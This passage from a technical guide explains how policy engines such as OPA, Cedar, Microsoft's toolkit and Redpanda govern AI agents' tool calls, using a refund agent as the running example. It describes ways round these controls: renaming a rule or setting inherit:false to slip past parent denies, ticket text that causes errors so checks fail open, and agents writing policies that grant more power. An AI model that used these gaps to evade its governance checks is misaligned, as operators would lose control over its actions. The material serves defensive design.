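The specification ranks the scopes in the order global, tenant, organisation, agent. The tutorial omits organisation, so a team that uses that level should test it. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a similar order for the company's agents, starting with the project's own rule, if there is one, and then the wider group's.

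The evaluator applies none of these strategies to a backend's verdict. The conflict resolver belongs to AgentMesh, a different part of the toolkit, and selects from a list of decisions supplied by the caller. The evaluator stops at its first decision, so it never has a second to compare. A backend's verdict also lacks the priority and scope that the resolver expects.

A developer can supply what is missing by evaluating the two sources separately:

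```
def candidate(name, scope, decision):
    action = "allow" if decision.allowed else "deny"
    return CandidateDecision(action=action, priority=0,
                             scope=scope, rule_name=name)

local = local_evaluator.evaluate(context)   # has no backends
central = opa.evaluate(context)

candidates = [candidate("company-opa", PolicyScope.GLOBAL, central)]
if local.matched_rule:
    candidates.append(
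        candidate(local.matched_rule, PolicyScope.AGENT, local))

resolver = PolicyConflictResolver(
    ConflictResolutionStrategy.DENY_OVERRIDES)
result = resolver.resolve(candidates)
```

Checking `matched_rule` keeps the evaluator's default action out of the comparison when no local rule matches. The priorities and scopes here are arbitrary, but they don't affect the result because `DENY_OVERRIDES` denies the call regardless. With `PRIORITY_FIRST_MATCH` or `MOST_SPECIFIC_WINS`, these arbitrary values would determine whether the $900 refund is allowed. The resolver also reports whether it found both an allow and a deny, so the audit log can record disagreements that the ordinary evaluator doesn't report. The drawback is that every call requires a query to OPA.

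### A parent's deny

The toolkit can also collect rules from a hierarchy of folders. A company puts a `governance.yaml` file in the root folder, and a team can add another in its own subfolder. If a team's rule has the same name as a company rule and sets `override: true`, it normally replaces the company rule. Microsoft's *Parent deny rules are immutable in policy merge* (2026) makes an exception for deny rules, so that a team can't cancel a restriction set in a folder above its own.

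In the specification's worked example, a rule called `no-delete` in the root folder denies `delete_resource` at priority 200. A file for the development environment defines another `no-delete`, which allows the same tool at priority 300 and sets `override: true`. The evaluator discards the second rule, logs a warning, and continues to deny deletions. If a team has a good reason to delete resources, the company has to change the root policy.

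But this protection depends on the rule's name. The specification adds a rule with a new name to the merged list, then sorts the list by priority. If the development team called its rule `dev-deletion`, the evaluator would test it first because of its priority of 300 and allow the deletion. According to the decision record, no subfolder can weaken a boundary set at the root, but the merge as specified doesn't guarantee this.

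There are simpler ways around the root policy. A file with `inherit: false` excludes every policy above it, including the denies. The default action comes from the most specific file, so a team's file can also replace a company-wide default of deny. This can happen by accident because a file that sets no default defaults to allow. A company that relies on folder policies should therefore restrict who can edit the files in subfolders, or at least reject `inherit: false` and require an explicit default.

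The rule might not help the shop anyway. The evaluator merges folder policies only if the developer has configured a root folder and the request contains a file path. A refund request has no file path, so unless the developer adds one, the evaluator uses the plain list of loaded rules.

The rule also doesn't protect a verdict from OPA or Cedar. The merge happens before evaluation and covers only YAML rules, while a backend returns a deny only when queried. A team can't override the company's `no-delete` rule with a rule of the same name, but any local allow still overrides the company's $500 limit in OPA.

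### When the order works well

Checking local rules first is fast. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that 99% of the policy engine's evaluations take less than 0.1 milliseconds. The toolkit can also run OPA as a command-line program, but according to Microsoft's tutorial this adds about 50 to 200 milliseconds per call, which is at least 500 times as long. Microsoft's *Keep policy evaluation deterministic and out of LLM control loops* (2026) gives a similar delay, "tens to hundreds of milliseconds", for guards that use a language model. A remote OPA server avoids starting a program each time but needs a network call.

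The difference matters less for the support agent, which has to wait for the model to produce each tool call anyway. It matters more for an agent that makes thousands of small calls, or when the policy server is in another region.

A team can keep much of the speed without overriding the central policy if its local rules allow only calls that the backend would also allow. The shop could replace `allow-refund` with a rule that allows refunds of up to $100, and remove `review-large-refund`. The evaluator would then approve the $50 refund without a network call and leave larger refunds to OPA. OPA's boolean can't require approval, so the $250 refund would go through without review unless the team put the approval check elsewhere, such as in an interceptor. The team would also need to revisit the rule if the company lowered its limit below $100.

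If the local rules contain only denies, the first-match order gives the same results as strictest wins. Both return deny when a local rule matches and the backend's verdict when none does. A build script can enforce the deny-only restriction by rejecting any local rule whose action is allow or audit. The guard then has to query the backend for every call it allows, so the team loses the time that local allow rules would save on routine approvals.

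The other advantage is that a team with a working approval process can make a local exception to serve a customer without waiting for another department to change the central policy. But the evaluator lets every local allow rule override the central limit, whether someone meant it as an exception or just forgot about the limit.

### What changed in version 5

The May specification was soon out of date. Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), the basis of the toolkit's version 5 policy layer, on 2 June, seventeen days after the draft's date. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes an engine whose manifest binds one policy to each checkpoint in the agent's run, with no sequence of local rules, backends and defaults. Each policy can be in Rego or Cedar, or can call custom code.

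The shop would therefore have to settle the conflict over the $900 refund when it writes the policy. It could put both sets of rules in one Rego policy, or write custom code that queries two sources and merges the results. The new engine removes the built-in preference for local rules, but one rule can still shadow another inside a policy. With Rego's `else` keyword, authors can list rules in order, and putting the approval rule before the $500 limit would send the refund to a supervisor again.

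Folder policies still exist, but the toolkit now combines them before the engine runs. According to Microsoft's *agt-policies* documentation, the Python package that does this finds the governance files, drops those whose scope doesn't cover the action, merges the remaining rules and builds a single manifest. It rejects governance files from outside the workspace. It also stores the finished Rego policy outside the folders the agent works in, so an agent that can write to those folders can't alter the policy between the merge and the evaluation.

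The new merge also prevents a child's allow from overriding a parent's deny when their conditions overlap, so renaming the rule to `dev-deletion` no longer bypasses the deny. Overlap is easy to detect when both rules name the same tool but harder when they use regular expressions, so a company with complicated conditions should test some calls that match both rules.

Older integrations can still use `GovernancePolicy`, the previous format for limits and tool lists. The package translates it into a manifest and a Rego policy called `agt_legacy_rules`. If merged governance rules exist but no checkpoint uses that policy, the package stops because the rules would never run.

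"Version 5" refers to the policy layer, while the toolkit as a whole was still at 4.1.0 in mid-June 2026. Microsoft's *Releases* dates 4.1.0 to 9 June and lists `agt-policies` 5.0.0 among its changes, although the package's own page describes an alpha version, 5.0.0a1. A team therefore can't tell from the toolkit's version number alone which order its guard follows. It can find out by adding a local rule that allows a harmless test tool, denying the same tool in the backend, and checking whether the call runs.

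## Expressing both sets of rules in one policy language

A team can translate its local rules into the backend's language and add them to the central policy. For each call, the guard then sends one request and gets one verdict, instead of merging two. The two sets of rules can still conflict, but whoever writes the combined policy has to settle the conflict in advance.

### Roles and policies in Redpanda

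Redpanda, a data-streaming company, takes this approach in its Agentic Data Plane, which sits between a company's agents and its data and checks every tool call. Redpanda's cloud platform already let organisations assign people roles such as Admin. The Agentic Data Plane turns each role assignment into a Cedar permit, and administrators add their own permits and forbids. According to Redpanda's *Control Who Can Do What*, no separate role check runs first, so there is "no second system to reason about".

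A forbid can take away access that a role granted. In an example from Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, a forbid stops contractors from reading any agent tagged as production, whatever their roles allow. If the guard checked roles first and stopped at the first match, it would never apply this rule to a contractor with the Admin role.

Redpanda's roles were easy to translate because a role only grants access, as a permit does. Admin is the only built-in role that grants anything in the Agentic Data Plane. Redpanda used to offer narrower roles, such as one for reading transcripts, but dropped them because a policy can grant the same access and add conditions. The shop's local rules are harder to translate because they also include a deny, an approval and an order of priority.

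Redpanda still has two places to edit permissions. Administrators can view the permits that come from roles, but to change one they have to edit the role assignment elsewhere in the platform.

### A ceiling on what agents can do

Redpanda also supplies policies that customers can't edit. One of them, the Agent capability ceiling, forbids every agent from:

- creating or revoking credentials, including its own;
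- creating, changing or deleting API keys;
- lifting its containment by changing a kill switch or a kill switch policy;
- controlling OAuth clients and providers, the settings for registering clients, or the store of access tokens.

An administrator could bind Redpanda's "Full access" template to an agent by mistake, and these forbids would still hold. But the documented list doesn't include writing access policies, which the template also grants. An agent with that template couldn't exempt itself from the ceiling, but it could write a permit that gives a user account more power. A company can close this gap with a forbid of its own:

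```
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action in [Action::"Policy.create", Action::"Policy.update",
             Action::"Policy.delete"],
  resource
);
```

When a person runs an agent, Redpanda checks the agent's tool calls against that person's permissions. It uses the agent's own permissions only when no person is involved. A forbid on `principal is Agent` doesn't match a request made in a person's name, so a company whose administrators run agents should test whether the ceiling still applies when they do.

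### Permits that grow by themselves

Actions in Redpanda have names such as `Agent.get` and `Budget.delete`. Each verb is also a group, so `Action::"delete"` covers every action ending in `.delete`. Redpanda refuses to save a permit like this one:

```
permit (principal in Group::"support", action in Action::"delete", resource);
```

A permit on a whole group can widen as the group grows. If Redpanda later added a resource type called `CustomerRecord` with a delete action, support staff could delete customer records right after the upgrade, without anyone editing the policy. Adding `resource is Budget` limits the permit to budgets. Limiting it to everything inside a named resource isn't enough, because a new type could appear there. Redpanda accepts a forbid on a whole group because adding to the group only blocks more.

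A permit that names no action can grow in the same way. Redpanda advises customers to review permits that test a tag but name neither an action nor a resource type. If the tag is on an agent, such a permit lets people create credentials for that agent, change its kill switch and read other users' conversations with it. The shop's central policy names each action it permits, so adding `issue_voucher` to the agent's tools wouldn't widen what the policy allows.

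### The shop's rules in Cedar

The shop first has to decide which merge rule the combined policy should reproduce. This version gives the same results as strictest wins:

```
// From the company
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_ticket", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

// From the support team
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
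when { context.amount > 100 }
unless { context has approved && context.approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete_record", resource);
```

The translation deliberately omits the team's rule allowing any other refund. That rule relied on the one above it to catch large refunds, so a literal translation would permit refunds of any size. Cedar needs only one matching permit, so a supervisor could then approve a $5,000 refund despite the company's $500 limit, which is only a condition on another permit. Adding a team's forbids to a shared Cedar policy set can only make the policy stricter, while adding its permits can make it more lenient. The team should therefore move only its restrictions, unless the company agrees to the extra access.

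**Priorities.** AWS proved that the order of Cedar policies can't affect a decision, so the local rules' priority numbers don't carry over. The author has to write their effect into the conditions. If the local rules have conditions c₁, c₂ and so on, from the highest priority to the lowest, rule i decides a call when:

```
cᵢ and not (c₁ or c₂ or … or cᵢ₋₁)
```

Cedar makes most of these exclusions unnecessary because a forbid overrides a permit. They are still needed where a more lenient rule had priority over a stricter one. Suppose the team had a high-priority rule that allowed `delete_record` for test accounts. The forbid would then need an `unless` clause for those accounts, and they would also need a permit.

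A service can also handle priorities outside the engine. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a Cedar-based service in which a deny counts only if it takes precedence under the configured priority. This avoids rewriting the conditions, but the same policies could then produce different decisions in an ordinary Cedar engine.

**Approval.** Cedar still returns only Allow or Deny, but the guard can work out the third verdict by sending a denied request again with `approved` set to true:

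| Tool call | `approved: false` | `approved: true` | Guard's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Allow | not needed | allow |
| `refund`, $50 | Allow | not needed | allow |
| `refund`, $250 | Deny | Allow | require approval |
| `refund`, $900 | Deny | Deny | deny |
| `delete_record` | Deny | Deny | deny |

The guard should send the second request before it contacts a supervisor, rather than rely on Cedar's list of determining policies. For the $900 refund, that list contains the approval forbid but doesn't show that a permit is missing, so a supervisor might approve a payment that Cedar would then deny again.

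The test `context has approved` is also necessary. Without it, Cedar would skip the forbid policy on any request that lacked the field, and the shop would pay the $250 refund without review. Redpanda's service instead denies the request when a forbid policy fails to evaluate. AWS recommends sorting agents' actions into three tiers (autonomous, notify and approve) and encoding them as Cedar policies. The notify and approve tiers would need a convention like this one.

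To reproduce a guard that allows unmatched calls, the policy author would have to add `permit (principal, action, resource);`, which would also permit `issue_voucher` and, after approval, a refund of any size. It is safer to search the guard's log for tools that no rule matched and permit the legitimate ones by name.

### The shop's rules in Rego

Rego can return all three verdicts, so the merge can take place inside the policy:

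```
package support

answers contains "allow" if input.tool == "read_ticket"

answers contains "allow" if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.args.amount <= 500
}

answers contains "require-approval" if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.args.amount > 100
}

answers contains "deny" if input.tool == "delete_record"

default verdict := "deny"

verdict := "deny" if {
    "deny" in answers
} else := "require-approval" if {
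    "require-approval" in answers
    "allow" in answers
} else := "allow" if {
    "allow" in answers
}
```

An approval counts only if another rule allows the call, so the default rule denies the $900 refund. This is current Rego syntax. Microsoft's migration examples use the older form `allow { ... }`, which OPA has rejected by default since version 1.0.

A more direct translation would give each local rule its own `verdict :=` line. The $250 refund would then match both the approval rule and the general allow rule, and OPA would stop with the error described in Open Policy Agent's *eval_conflict_error*. OPA also can't compile two `default` lines for the same rule, according to Open Policy Agent's *rego_type_error*. If the local rules default to allow and the central policy defaults to deny, the two teams have to choose one default before the policy will load.

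| Local rules | In Cedar | In Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | a forbid | a rule that adds "deny" |
| Allow | a permit, which may widen access | a rule that adds "allow", with the same risk |
| Priority | rewritten conditions | an `else` chain |
| Require approval | a conditional forbid and a second request | a third value |
| Default of allow | a permit for everything | the policy's single default |

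### The Brain API experiment

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested a translation in the opposite direction by trying to express Cedar's published example policies in a simpler rule language. Brain API is a prototype that decides which service may carry out an agent's task. Its rules compare a field with a fixed value, much like the YAML rules in Microsoft's toolkit.

The examples came without expected answers, so Chernov took the answers from Cedar's command-line tool. The requests covered every combination of principal, action and resource in an example's data. For the parts of a video-streaming example that the prototype could express, the results were:

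| Cedar's answer | Requests | Prototype agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 71 | 71 |
| Allow | 10 | 7 |

The prototype agreed on 78 of 81 requests, but a program that denied everything would have agreed on 71. The ten allowed requests are the harder test, and the prototype wrongly denied three of them because they depended on time-limited permissions that its language couldn't express. Chernov points out that the prototype never allowed a request that Cedar denied. That is reassuring for this example, but it depends on which policies the translation left out. Omitting a permit can only cause wrong denials, but a call can get through if a forbid is missing.

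Even after Chernov extended the language, it could express only 8 of the 35 conditions in the Cedar examples. The main obstacle, which affected 24 of the 35 policy statements, was comparing one entity with another, as in a rule that only a document's owner may share it. This is a reason against moving a central Cedar policy into simple local rules, but little reason against moving the shop's rules into Cedar, since those rules only compare a tool's name or an amount with a constant.

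Chernov found a more basic problem before sending any requests. The prototype originally allowed everything that no rule denied, so its allow rules had no effect. Under that default, a Cedar policy set would allow every request that no forbid matches. The shop's central policy has two permits and no forbids, so all five calls would go through without an error, including the $900 refund and the deletion. Chernov changed the prototype to support denying by default.

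In an earlier trial with Kubernetes policies, the prototype gave the expected answer in 37 of 42 cases. All five mistakes involved exemptions, and Chernov says inspecting the rules would not have revealed the defect.

### Replaying recorded requests

Before switching to a translated policy, a team can run recorded requests through the old and new engines and compare the verdicts. Some tools automate part of this. Styra's *log-replay* runs past decisions against changed policies or data and lists those that might change. CapFence Labs' *Replay engine model* gives the example of a $5,000 transfer whose verdict changes from "require approval" to "deny".

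The recorded requests should come from the guard, because OPA's log leaves out any call that the local rules decided first. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes entries with the input, the result and the policy version for calls that do reach OPA. An entry can also store the results of functions that might return something different next time, such as web requests, but OPA drops these results if the entry gets too large.

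A replay can also give misleading results if the log has missing or altered data. If OPA erased the refund amount for privacy, the new policy would deny a refund during the replay that the old one allowed. OPA lists erased and altered fields in each entry, so the test can exclude those requests. A company can also configure OPA to drop certain entries. If OPA dropped every allowed request, the replay couldn't show which legitimate calls the new policy would block.

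A comparison of the old and new rules should cover the full verdict, including its message. Microsoft's migration tutorial includes a helper that runs the old and new rules separately but compares only whether each allowed the call. In Microsoft's *Approval workflows*, a rule that requires approval denies the call with the message "requires human approval", and the guard's code checks for that phrase. If the new policy denied the same call without the phrase, the helper would report a match, but the call would no longer reach a reviewer.

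Once the team has decided what the verdict should be, it can turn a recorded request into a permanent test. Styra's *Rego cheat sheet* shows how to replace the input in a test, which for the $250 refund looks like this:

```
test_refund_250 if {
    verdict == "require-approval" with input as {
        "tool": "refund",
        "args": {"ticket": 4812, "amount": 250}
    }
}
```

Recorded requests may not include values close to a limit. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less" but writes the condition as `context.input.amount < 500`, which denies a refund of exactly $500. A replay would expose this mistake only if the log contained a refund of that amount. The shop should add requests to the replay that are just below, exactly at and just above each of its two limits.

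Cedar's developers test on a much larger scale, generating millions of combinations of policies, data and requests to check that the production engine agrees with a formal model (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). A solver can prove that two policies agree on every request, if it supports their language.

### Running the old and new rules in parallel

Microsoft's tutorial also suggests a "Migration Bridge", which loads the old YAML rules and the new Rego policy into one evaluator so that the team can compare their decisions in the audit log. But this evaluator stops at the first match, so OPA receives only one of the shop's five calls, `read_ticket`. The log contains only one decision for each call, so the team can't compare the two policies. A mistake in the Rego refund rule would stay hidden until someone deleted the YAML files.

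A true parallel run needs two evaluators, each with only its own rules. Both have to evaluate every call using the same facts, but only the old verdict takes effect:

```
old = old_rules.evaluate(facts)     # takes effect
new = new_policy.evaluate(facts)    # logged only
record(facts, old, new)
return old
```

In production, the second evaluation should run in the background so that a slow or broken policy can't delay the agent. The log should also record errors, because in Microsoft's evaluator an OPA error triggers the default action, which is normally allow. A broken policy would therefore appear to agree with the old rules on every call those rules allow.

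AgentCore has a built-in test for individual Cedar policies. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the gateway evaluates a policy in this mode on every request but leaves it out of the enforced decision. The gateway also counts the requests on which the policy would have changed that decision. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic.

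That count can mislead a team that is replacing several policies, because AgentCore tests each one separately against the policies already in force. Suppose the shop tests a permit for `issue_voucher` and a forbid on vouchers over $50. The gateway already denies every voucher, so the forbid's count would be zero. The permit's count would include an $80 voucher, even though the two policies together would deny it. The test also wouldn't show the effect of replacing the $500 refund permit with a $300 one, because the old permit stays in force. The shop could test the lower limit as a forbid on refunds over $300.

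AgentCore can also run a whole policy engine in log-only mode, so a team could test a complete new policy while the guard inside the agent keeps enforcing the old rules. But if the guard blocks a call before it reaches the gateway, the call is not checked against the new policy. The test would therefore miss calls that the old rules deny and the new ones would allow, which are the most dangerous mistakes. To include them, the guard would have to send a copy of each blocked request to a separate test evaluator.

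*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS replaced an authorisation engine. Throughout 2023, AWS ran the new engine beside the old one, first on 0.1% of samples and eventually on all of them. This revealed seven kinds of mismatch, including one caused by the new engine ignoring milliseconds in dates. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. AWS switched over in 2024 and kept the old engine running for a month as a check. The shop's agent makes far too few calls to find rare differences this way, so generated requests matter more for it.

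### The cost of a single policy set

With everything in one policy set, a reviewer can read the approval rule next to the $500 limit, and a release can change both together. But the support team can no longer update its refund rule along with the refund tool. It has to ask the central policy's owners to make the change or get permission to edit the shared policies. Letting teams edit them is risky in Cedar, because one broad permit policy from any team can widen access for everyone. The company could let teams add forbid policies freely and require central approval for permit policies.

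A shared release process needs to check how policies behave as well as what their text says. The `diff` command in Redpanda's *rpk ai policy* shows which policies and fields a release would change, but not which tool calls would be decided differently. The company would still need to replay requests before each release to find those calls. Redpanda also validates a policy only when someone submits its text, so a policy saved before a schema change can stay in use without being checked against the new schema.

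A mistake in a shared policy can also stop administrators from fixing it. One of Redpanda's examples forbids every action, including editing policies, by users outside two approved networks, so an administrator on any other network can't remove the rule.

The biggest loss from combining the rules is the independent check. When two separate sources decide and the stricter decision wins, the local rules still deny `delete_record` even if someone adds a central permit for every tool. In a combined policy, a forbid also blocks the call, but the person editing the permits may be able to delete it. Separate ownership is still possible, as in Redpanda's capability ceiling, where customers can't change the forbids. But those forbids depend on the same engine and the same description of the request as every other policy.

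For the shop, it makes sense to move the approval rule into the central policy and keep two simple deny rules in the guard, one for `delete_record` and one for refunds over $500. The refund rule duplicates the company's limit, so any change to the limit would have to be made in both places. The duplication is worthwhile because the guard's check still works if someone breaks the central policy.

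## When the policy service fails or gives no usable answer

A local copy of the $500 limit protects the shop if someone breaks the central policy. The policy can also be correct while the backend fails to apply it, or applies only part of it. Five things can go wrong, and each looks different to the guard:

| What went wrong | What the guard sees |
|---|---|
| The backend is unreachable or slow | a refused connection or a timeout |
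| The backend returns an error | an HTTP error status or a filled error field |
| The backend has no result | from OPA, HTTP 200 without a `result` |
| One policy fails and the others succeed | an ordinary allow or deny, sometimes with an error in the diagnostics |
| A simplified evaluator answers instead | an ordinary allow or deny |

When a guard can't get a valid decision, it fails closed if it denies the call and fails open if it allows it. A refused connection is easy to notice, but a skipped policy or a substitute evaluator can produce an allow decision that looks the same as a normal one.

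### Slow and unreachable backends

The guard needs a time limit for each query. The OPA and Cedar backends in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit wait up to five seconds by default. The toolkit queries its backends one after another, so two unresponsive backends could delay a call by ten seconds. Envoy, an open-source network proxy that can check each request with an outside service, has a default limit of 200 milliseconds (Envoy, *External Authorization*).

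The toolkit's latency figures don't help much in choosing between these because neither covers a request to an OPA server that is already running, so a team has to measure that latency itself. Microsoft (2026) reports under 0.1 milliseconds for the toolkit's own policy engine, and starting OPA from the command line takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, as mentioned earlier. A service that started OPA this way behind Envoy would run close to Envoy's default time limit. Envoy records how long each check took but leaves the field empty if the check didn't complete, so the recorded times can look normal during an outage.

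Short time limits are a bigger problem for agents because one task involves many calls. If 1% of queries time out and the agent makes 20 calls per ticket, about 18% of tickets hit at least one timeout (1 − 0.99²⁰). A policy query changes nothing, so the guard can safely repeat it once, as long as both attempts fit within an overall time limit. Repeating the query helps when a packet is lost, but not when the server is overloaded, because the extra queries would slow it further.

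ai-tool-guard's example for OPA sets no time limit. If the server accepts the connection and then hangs, the tool call waits for as long as the JavaScript runtime allows. No money goes out, but the agent can't tell the customer about the delay either.

### Failing closed and failing open

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a decision record for the toolkit, requires the toolkit to deny a call when policy evaluation fails with an error. Otherwise, an attacker could switch off every control by causing errors, for example with malformed input or by exhausting the server's resources. A faulty policy will therefore block legitimate calls. The record justifies this on the grounds that people notice blocked calls and fix the cause, whereas errors that let calls through can go unnoticed.

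Attackers can cause such errors through an agent, since text in a support ticket can influence the arguments the model writes. One of Envoy's sample configurations forwards only the first 1,024 bytes of a request's body, so a long argument before the refund amount would leave the policy service with incomplete JSON. If the service then returned a server error and Envoy failed open, the refund would go through unchecked.

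Envoy fails open only if someone sets `failure_mode_allow` to true. The `failure_mode_allowed` counter then tracks the requests Envoy let through, separately from errors and real denials. A company that uses the setting should have an alert on that counter, because users won't complain about requests that succeed.

TrueFoundry's *OPA Guardrails* describes a gateway whose default setting, "Enforce But Ignore On Error", blocks a request when OPA denies it but allows it when the OPA server fails. TrueFoundry recommends this setting where availability matters more than strict enforcement. It may suit a filter on chatbot answers, but it is a poor default for a tool that pays out money.

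An outage affects the shop's five calls differently under the two main merge rules:

| Merge rule | `read_ticket` | $50 | $250 | $900 | `delete_record` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest wins, backend working | allow | allow | approval | deny | deny |
| Strictest wins, failing closed | deny | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| Strictest wins, failing open | allow | allow | approval | approval | deny |
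| Local first, backend working | allow | allow | approval | approval | deny |
| Local first, failing closed | deny | allow | approval | approval | deny |
| Local first, failing open | allow | allow | approval | approval | deny |

When local rules run first, only `read_ticket` reaches the backend, so an outage has little effect. Oddly, though, if the system fails closed, the agent can still pay refunds but can't read the tickets containing the refund requests.

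Under strictest wins, failing closed stops the agent completely. Failing open gives the same results as local first, so the $900 refund goes to a supervisor who may not know about the company's limit. A local deny rule for refunds over $500 would block that refund, but it wouldn't block calls to a tool that no local rule mentions, so the agent could issue vouchers for as long as the outage lasted.

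The guard can treat tools differently during an outage. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* for AegisAgent, a small open-source project, allows only low-risk calls that read data to continue in a reduced form when a component fails. The shop could set an outage verdict for each tool: allow for `read_ticket`, require approval for `refund`, and deny for everything else. The guard would merge that verdict with the local one as usual. The agent could then keep reading tickets and drafting replies, while every refund waited for a person's approval. The approval request should state that the guard couldn't check the central policy.

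### Reporting a backend error

When OPA returns an HTTP error, ai-tool-guard's example throws an exception, which the library passes on to the code that called the tool. Neither the tool nor the local rules run, and the agent's whole task may stop. The documentation suggests a wrapper that catches the exception and returns a deny with the reason "Policy backend unavailable; failing closed."

AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit for building AI applications, does this without a wrapper. According to *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, its OPA function turns a backend error into a denial, gives the error message as the reason, and lets the agent's run continue. Letting the run continue seems better for the shop, since one failed query shouldn't end a conversation with a customer. The guard should still log the failure separately, or an outage will look like a sudden rise in forbidden requests.

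The Agent Governance Toolkit is harder to predict, because Microsoft's draft specification of May 2026 gives two different instructions:

- Its section on backends keeps to the order described earlier. The evaluator skips a backend that returns an error and, if they all fail, applies the default action, which is normally allow.
- Its section on failures requires a deny on any unhandled exception, and lists "errors communicating with external backends" among the cases.

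Every implementation must follow both instructions, which are compatible only if "unhandled" is read strictly. The toolkit's own OPA backend catches a timeout or a refused connection and reports it in the `error` field, so no exception reaches the evaluator and the default action applies. A custom backend that let the exception through would cause a deny. The same outage could therefore have opposite results, depending on whether the backend catches the exception. The default action works as an option to fail open, which the decision record rules out. The record also lists backend timeouts among the errors, so a deny was clearly intended.

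A guard that relies entirely on OPA is the most exposed, because the specification sets the default action to allow when no local policy file is loaded. With OPA down, all five of the shop's calls would go through, including the deletion. The line `default allow := false` in the Rego policy wouldn't help, because OPA must be running to evaluate it.

The simplest fix is a local policy file that sets the default action to deny. It has to be the first file loaded, because the evaluator ignores the default in any later file unless it is using folder policies. If the team needs a default of allow for other reasons, it can wrap the backend instead:

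```
class DenyOnError:
    def __init__(self, inner):
        self.inner = inner
        self.name = inner.name

    def evaluate(self, context):
        decision = self.inner.evaluate(context)
        if decision.error is None:
            return decision
        return BackendDecision(
            allowed=False, action="deny", backend=self.name,
            reason=f"backend failed: {decision.error}")
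```

The wrapper leaves `error` empty in its own answer, so the evaluator accepts the deny as a decision. If the shop runs a second OPA server with the same policy as a standby, only the last backend should have the wrapper, because the evaluator should skip a failed backend when the next one can apply the same policy. Either fix needs a test in which someone stops OPA and calls a tool that no local rule mentions.

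Microsoft's later Agent Control Specification removes the ambiguity. If evaluation fails at runtime, the engine denies the call, leaves its arguments unchanged and gives a reason that begins with `runtime_error:`. Policies may not use that prefix, so an operator can count failures separately from policy denials. Microsoft says fail-closed handling also covers the evidence that a policy relies on, which matters if the shop uses a classifier to detect fraud.

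### HTTP 200 without a result

OPA can respond successfully without making a decision. If the requested rule has no value, Open Policy Agent's data endpoint returns status 200 and leaves out the `result` key. Without its default line, the shop's policy would produce this for the $900 refund:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK

{}
```

With `default allow := false`, the body is `{"result": false}`. The default also makes it easier to detect other faults. A misspelled path, such as `/v1/data/suport/allow`, gives `{}` for every call, and so does an OPA server that has started without its policies. No default line can help there, because OPA doesn't find the rule that the line belongs to. Once the policy has a default, a missing result therefore means that something is broken, and the guard can treat it as a failure:

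```
const body = await response.json();
if (body.result === true) return "allow";
if (body.result === false) return "deny";
throw new Error("OPA gave no usable result");
```

This code also rejects the object that OPA returns when the guard requests a whole package by mistake. ai-tool-guard's example safely treats a missing result as a denial, but it records the reason as "OPA policy denied", so someone investigating would look for a rule that doesn't exist. A guard that blocks only when the result is `false` would allow every call until the policy loaded. Users reported a similar fault in Cursor's hooks, which treated an empty reply as approval.

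OPA also returns 200 for a denial, so the status code alone doesn't show the decision. agentgateway's HTTP check allows a request on any 2xx status, so connecting it directly to OPA's data endpoint would allow all five calls. The connection needs an adapter that turns a false or missing result into an error status. OPA's older `/v0/data` endpoint returns 404 for an undefined result, but it would still return 200 with `false` for a policy that defaults to `false`.

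### One rule fails and the others succeed

A single failing condition can change the answer without stopping the evaluation. In Rego, this can happen when a built-in function fails. By default, the expression that called the function becomes undefined and OPA carries on. Suppose the shop rewrote its refund rule to accept amounts sent as text:

```
too_large if to_number(input.args.amount) > 500

allow if {
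    input.tool == "refund"
    not too_large
}
```

If the model writes the amount as "900 USD", `to_number` fails and `too_large` is undefined. The condition `not too_large` is then true, so OPA allows the refund. If the refund function accepts that format, the shop pays $900. The original rule, which requires `input.args.amount <= 500`, is safer because a failure leaves the permission, rather than the prohibition, undefined.

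The query parameter `strict-builtin-errors` makes OPA stop and return an error when a built-in function fails. The guard can add it to each request, and a team can test it by sending an amount like this one.

Cedar handles errors one policy at a time. Suppose the shop requires customers to prove their identity before they get a refund:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
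unless { context.customer_verified };
```

The guard adds `customer_verified: true` to the context once the customer has done so, and otherwise leaves the field out. For a $50 refund to an unverified customer, Cedar evaluates the policies like this:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Permit `read_ticket` | not satisfied, because the action is different |
| Permit `refund` up to $500 | satisfied |
| Forbid `refund` unless verified | error, because the field is missing |

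Cedar skips the forbid, finds a matching permit and returns Allow. The local rules also allow a $50 refund, so the shop pays it. For a verified customer, the forbid evaluates normally and doesn't apply, so it never blocks anyone. One Cloud Please's *Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023) describes the same problem with a policy that should keep outsiders away from an administrative endpoint.

Cedar deliberately skips policies that cause errors because its designers didn't want one faulty policy to block every request. The error-handling setting in its source code has only one value, `Skip`, and a unit test checks that an Allow decision stands when a forbid policy fails because it reads a missing field.

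That argument is stronger for permits than for forbids, because skipping a broken forbid can grant access, while skipping a broken permit can only withhold it. The risk of a total shutdown also depends on how the policy is written. Cedar checks a policy's principal, action and resource before its conditions, and those checks can't produce errors. An error in the forbid above could therefore block refunds but not `read_ticket`. Only a broken forbid that names no action could block everything.

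Redpanda's Cedar-based service does the opposite and denies a request when a forbid policy causes an error. In the shop's example, this would block refunds to unverified customers, as the policy's author intended. It can also block too much. Reading a tag that a resource lacks is an error, so a forbid on agents tagged "confidential" would deny access to every untagged agent if it didn't first check that the tag exists. Redpanda rejects such policies when someone tries to save them. A forbid that reads the caller's network address also denies the request if the service can't determine the address, and Redpanda doesn't let authors check for a missing address first. For agents that can pay refunds or delete records, denying on error is a better default than Cedar's if the denial names the faulty policy, as Redpanda's does.

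A team using the ordinary Cedar engine has three remedies, which work best together.

**Guard the attribute.** A `has` test prevents the error, but its position in a forbid matters. Suppose the company also wants to block refunds with a fraud score above 80:

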